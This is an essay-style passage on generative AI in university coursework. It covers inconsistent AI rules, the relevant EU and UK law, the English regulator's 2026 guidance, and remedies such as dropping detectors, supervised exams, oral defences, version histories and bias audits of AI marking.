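Students may find it hypocritical if lecturers use AI while telling them not to. In *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess*, Goodman (2026) reports that the Office for Students and Advance HE warn that undeclared AI use could undermine confidence in academic standards, particularly if academics aren't open about their own use. The two bodies advise universities to tell students where staff have used AI in teaching materials and feedback.

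Identical rules on AI for students and lecturers would make little sense, because an essay is evidence of what the student can do, whereas a comment on it isn't a test of the lecturer. But both should be honest about who did the work and check anything AI produced. A lecturer who sends out AI comments without reading them has failed to do the job, even if the university permits AI.

Inconsistent rules for students are harder to defend. *The perfect storm*, a report on AI and assessment, finds that students on the same degree can face different rules from one module or tutor to the next. HEPI's *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026) describes students who don't know what is allowed and worry about being accused of cheating. The OIA says that a disability or a different first language may affect how well a student understands the rules. Adding a short list of permitted and forbidden uses of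 AI to each assignment would take almost no work.

Even clear rules on AI use are hard to enforce. The Office for Students found that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student has followed their AI policy. If a lecturer allows AI for grammar but not for ideas, honest students will follow the rule, but dishonest ones can ignore it with little risk.

### Adults who choose to learn less

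University students are adults, and many will use AI at work. If a student would rather learn to direct a chatbot than to write unaided, it isn't obvious why a university should interfere. They are free to skip lectures or forget everything after the exam.

But other people also use a degree to judge what its holder can do, as when patients rely on a nurse's training or employers on a graduate's marks. Students can choose how to learn, but that doesn't entitle them to a certificate for a skill they haven't shown.

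Students' choice to use AI may not be very free. Some told the Office for Students that they felt pressured to use it because they were busy or thought it the safest way to get a good grade, even when they doubted that it helped them learn. A student who prefers to write alone can get lower marks than classmates who use AI. Keeping AI out of some assessments gives that student a fair chance. A ban on AI in private study is harder to justify, because students bear most of the consequences themselves and a lecturer can explain the evidence on tutoring and delegation instead.

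### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's "high-risk" category includes software that evaluates learning outcomes and software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests. AI marking of university essays therefore falls into this category. AI-text detectors are a less clear case, because a take-home essay may not count as a test.

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks such as bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Universities that use one must put a competent person in charge and tell students when it helps make decisions about them. For some serious decisions, they must also explain the part the system played. A university that sets up a general chatbot to mark essays may take on the maker's duties as well.

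These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't bind a British university that marks its students' work in Britain.

Data-protection law already applies to automated marking. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids an organisation to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone, unless a law authorises the decision, a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. The UK relaxed its own version in February 2026 and now allows most such decisions, but the organisation must tell the person, let them respond and offer a human review. A final degree mark would probably count as serious, while a comment on a practice essay wouldn't.

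Under both sets of rules, a lecturer who approves AI marks without looking at the essays may not count as human involvement. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A detector score might count as one too if a misconduct panel nearly always follows it, but the cases described earlier didn't test that argument.

A university can break discrimination law without intending to treat anyone unfairly. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when a practice applies to everyone but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. First language isn't a protected characteristic, but race is, and that includes nationality and national origin. If a university's AI detector wrongly flagged international students much more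 often than home students, the university would have to show that it couldn't reasonably have protected its degrees in a less harmful way. This would be difficult if more accurate detectors or supervised assessments were available. A student bringing a claim would first need evidence of the disadvantage, and no independent study has compared Turnitin's results across groups.

The Act also requires universities to make reasonable adjustments for disabled students. Universities don't have to lower the academic standard, but they may have to change how a student shows they have met it.

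### What England's regulator now expects

The Office for Students published its research with Advance HE on 11 November 2026, along with guidance for universities. The researchers held workshops, round tables and interviews between June and September. *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector* (McVitty, 2026) reports that 91 of the more than 300 participants were students or student representatives.

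Some participants described classmates who used AI to finish an assessment in minutes and got marks similar to those of students who worked alone. Conversations like these can reveal a problem without showing how common it is. Even the widely reported claim that AI has made it "close to impossible" to assess coursework fairly came from one participant, according to *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026).

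Under the regulator's guidance, universities must oversee any use of AI in feedback, design assessments that test students' own knowledge and skills, and make sure students learn to use AI well. The regulator expects secure assessment to be the most effective way to test what students know and can do themselves in many cases. Josh Fleming, a director at the regulator, called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment", according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). If a university fails to meet the regulator's requirements, the regulator can impose conditions on its registration, fine it or suspend some of its funding.

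Fleming and a colleague from Advance HE were more cautious, writing in a guest post for HEPI that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation. A university therefore seems more likely to face penalties for ignoring the problem than for trying something unusual.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the advice. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, thinks a push for in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). Rust objects more to how people have read the report, which uses the word "traditional" only once, when it mentions closed-book exams as one kind of secure assessment among several. The report also supports assessments that build in AI and reflect real work. On this reading, a university could meet the regulator's expectations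 with presentations or practical tests, without returning to three-hour exams.

McVitty, who edits the higher education website Wonkhe, finds the conclusions fairly obvious. Many universities already know they need to change their assessments but have little money and no plan to follow. McVitty would have preferred more on how to change them. The complaint is fair, because nearly every remedy that gives good evidence of students' own ability needs more staff time.

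The regulator gives the University of Bath's "two-lane" model as one example. Each assessment either takes place in a closed setting without AI or assumes that students will use it. This removes essays that allow some uses of AI but not others, so staff don't have to guess who broke the rules. However, assessments that assume AI use may unfairly disadvantage students who object to AI or can't afford the best models.

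### Comparing the remedies

| Change | What the evidence supports | Main cost | Who may lose out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch detectors off | It ends false flags by software, with unknown effects on cheating | Loss of a possible lead | Honest students competing with undetected AI users |
| Supervised exams | They give secure evidence of unaided work | Rooms, invigilators and adjustments | Some disabled students; slow writers in English |
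| Oral defence | It can test understanding, but may not prove authorship | Staff time | Students with social anxiety or speech difficulties |
| Drafts and version histories | They add useful evidence, mostly tested in controlled settings | Privacy and staff time | Students who dictate or draft on paper |
| An attempt before AI help | It is promising, with little direct testing | Class time | Students who find it hard to start writing |
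| Hiding identity from AI | It removes cues that are known to change comments | Almost none | Students who want comments adapted to their needs |
| Audits by group | They can reveal bias that an average hides | Extra human marking | Groups too small to measure |
| Human final marks | AI marks are still only moderately accurate | Staff time | Students with a biased or erratic examiner |

### Switching detectors off

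Vanderbilt University disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so even the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed would have meant about 750 false flags. Vanderbilt also objected that Turnitin didn't explain how the detector reached its results. Australian Catholic University stopped using the detector in March 2025, the University of Cape Town followed that October, and Curtin University in Australia announced that it would turn the detector off from January 2026.

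Students can't rebut an AI detector's score, however rarely it is wrong, and this is a better reason to stop using scores as evidence than the claim that detectors don't work. HEPI reports that MIT's Sloan School of Management has reached that conclusion, but it is too sweeping, since the best commercial detectors made very few errors on human writing in the tests described earlier.

No study reviewed here measures what happened to cheating or false accusations after a university switched its detector off. Without a detector, lecturers may rely more on instinct. FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments study finds* describes research on qualifications at the level of England's A-levels, in which human markers wrongly suspected some honest work. The supposed signs of AI, such as superficial answers that miss the point of the question, were also common among weaker students. Dropping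 detectors could therefore shift some of the risk of false accusation from fluent, formal writers to struggling ones.

Watermarks could one day provide firmer evidence. A developer builds a hidden statistical pattern into a model's choice of words, and a matching program looks for it. But Hao points out that modest paraphrasing can erase the pattern, and students can use a model that doesn't add one.

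Policing AI use also takes time. HEPI's *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education* argues that interpreting unclear rules and settling disputed cases gives staff extra work that doesn't improve students' learning. A university that stops investigating flagged writing could spend those hours improving its assessments.

### Exams and who they suit

A supervised exam largely settles who did the work. This can matter a great deal, as in the ALEKS results described earlier, where students' scores with and without supervision moved in opposite directions after ChatGPT's release. UCL's law school is using more in-person assessment for this reason, according to Dyson's *More scrutiny of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*.

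However, an exam can't test everything an essay can, because students don't have weeks to find sources or time to abandon a weak argument and write a better one. Its value therefore depends on the subject. A mathematics student told Goodman that exams are "far more useful in the age of AI". Replacing essays with exams would be a greater loss for a history student, who needs to learn how to build a long argument from evidence.

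Timed exams can also measure things the course isn't meant to test. A student with dyslexia may need longer to read the questions, and one with chronic pain may be unable to write for three hours. Extra time, a computer and rest breaks help, but not when a student's condition flares up on the day. Someone who thinks in another language may understand the subject well and still run out of time.

A supervised essay can reduce these problems. Students could research a question for two weeks, then write their answer on locked-down computers with a page of their own notes and more time than most of them need. AI might have helped with the notes, but each student would have to turn them into an argument. This format keeps some of the research that a closed-book exam leaves out.

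### Asking students to explain their work

An oral defence, or viva, works best when it is held soon after submission and for every student, because then nobody has to treat it as an accusation. This takes a lot of staff time. If two members of staff spend 15 minutes with each of 300 students, they spend a combined 150 hours, not counting preparation.

Choosing one student in ten at random would cut that to 15 hours and still give everyone a reason to understand what they submit. But it wouldn't test the students who aren't chosen, and a poor performance still doesn't show that AI wrote the essay.

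Oral exams also carry a legal risk. In 2024, the High Court in London upheld a finding that the University of Bristol had discriminated against Natasha Abrahart, a physics student with severe social anxiety who died in 2018. The university had failed to make reasonable adjustments to its oral assessments. Universities that add oral defences will need alternatives, such as written questions in a quiet supervised room, for students who can explain their work but not aloud under pressure.

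### Drafts and keystrokes

HEPI also recommends staged submissions, in which students hand in a plan and a draft before the final essay. This lets lecturers comment while students can still use the feedback. Staged submissions are less useful as proof of authorship, because a chatbot can also write a plan and a rough draft.

A recording of the writing process is harder to fake. Hao explains that people composing a text typically pause, type in bursts, and go back to revise, while people copying out a finished text do this much less. Studies have used these patterns to distinguish composition from copying. But the method works best on supervised, computer-based tests that record every keystroke, and a student at home could still ask AI for an argument and then put it in their own words.

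Version histories create a new risk of false suspicion, because a student who dictates, writes the first draft by hand or uses a disability aid may produce an unusual one. Constant recording is also intrusive. Universities would avoid most of this harm by letting students choose whether to offer their version history as a defence, provided that panels don't treat its absence as a sign of guilt.

### Designing better tasks

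A lecturer can ask students to attempt an argument before they use AI, so that they have their own view to compare with the AI's version. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese physics experiment described earlier, in which the weakest students gained when they had to try problems again before seeing help, but that study did not involve essay writing.

Students can skip the attempt to write on their own when they work at home. Twenty minutes of handwriting at the start of a seminar would be more reliable and would take only class time. Students who struggle to begin writing could talk through their ideas with a tutor first.

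The Open University recommends questions that require students to apply what they have learned to a realistic situation or to reflect on specific examples from their own work. Students may well learn more from such questions than from a standard essay title. These questions are less secure than they seem, because a student can describe the situation to a chatbot or have it invent the examples. Lecturers would have to keep testing their questions against the latest models.

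### Making AI marking and comments safer

Leaving out a student's name, gender, race and disability is the easiest safeguard against biased AI comments. In the *Marked Pedagogies* study, a single sentence about the student changed the comments on an identical essay. Leaving out these details won't remove cues in the essay itself, such as non-native phrasing or a personal story. Some students may want to tell the AI about a disability such as dyslexia so that it keeps its comments short, and they should be able to decide for themselves whether to disclose it.

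A university has to test the system on its own essays to find out whether any bias remains. The University of Cambridge's *OpRaise Report* also recommends such testing to check accuracy. Examiners would mark a sample without seeing the AI marks or the students' identities. The university would then compare the AI and human marks for each group of students, among essays that examiners rated equally good. Two independent examiners for each essay would be better than one, because the university may otherwise mistake an examiner's error for the AI's.

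Auditing an AI marker for bias takes more essays than a single course can usually supply. If the difference between AI and human marks has a standard deviation of about 7 points, a university would need roughly 190 essays from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point bias. A department with 30 disabled students can't do that alone. Universities could pool their results, but they would need to protect sensitive data about race and disability. They would also have to repeat the audit whenever the model changed.

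Until such audits exist, having a human decide the final mark is the safer default, but it won't protect a student from a biased or erratic examiner. Anonymous marking and a second marker for borderline or failing essays would help. AI could also flag essays where its mark differs widely from the first examiner's, so that a second person reads them. Because AI tends to mark the best essays too low and the worst too high, the university should also send some essays for a second reading at random.
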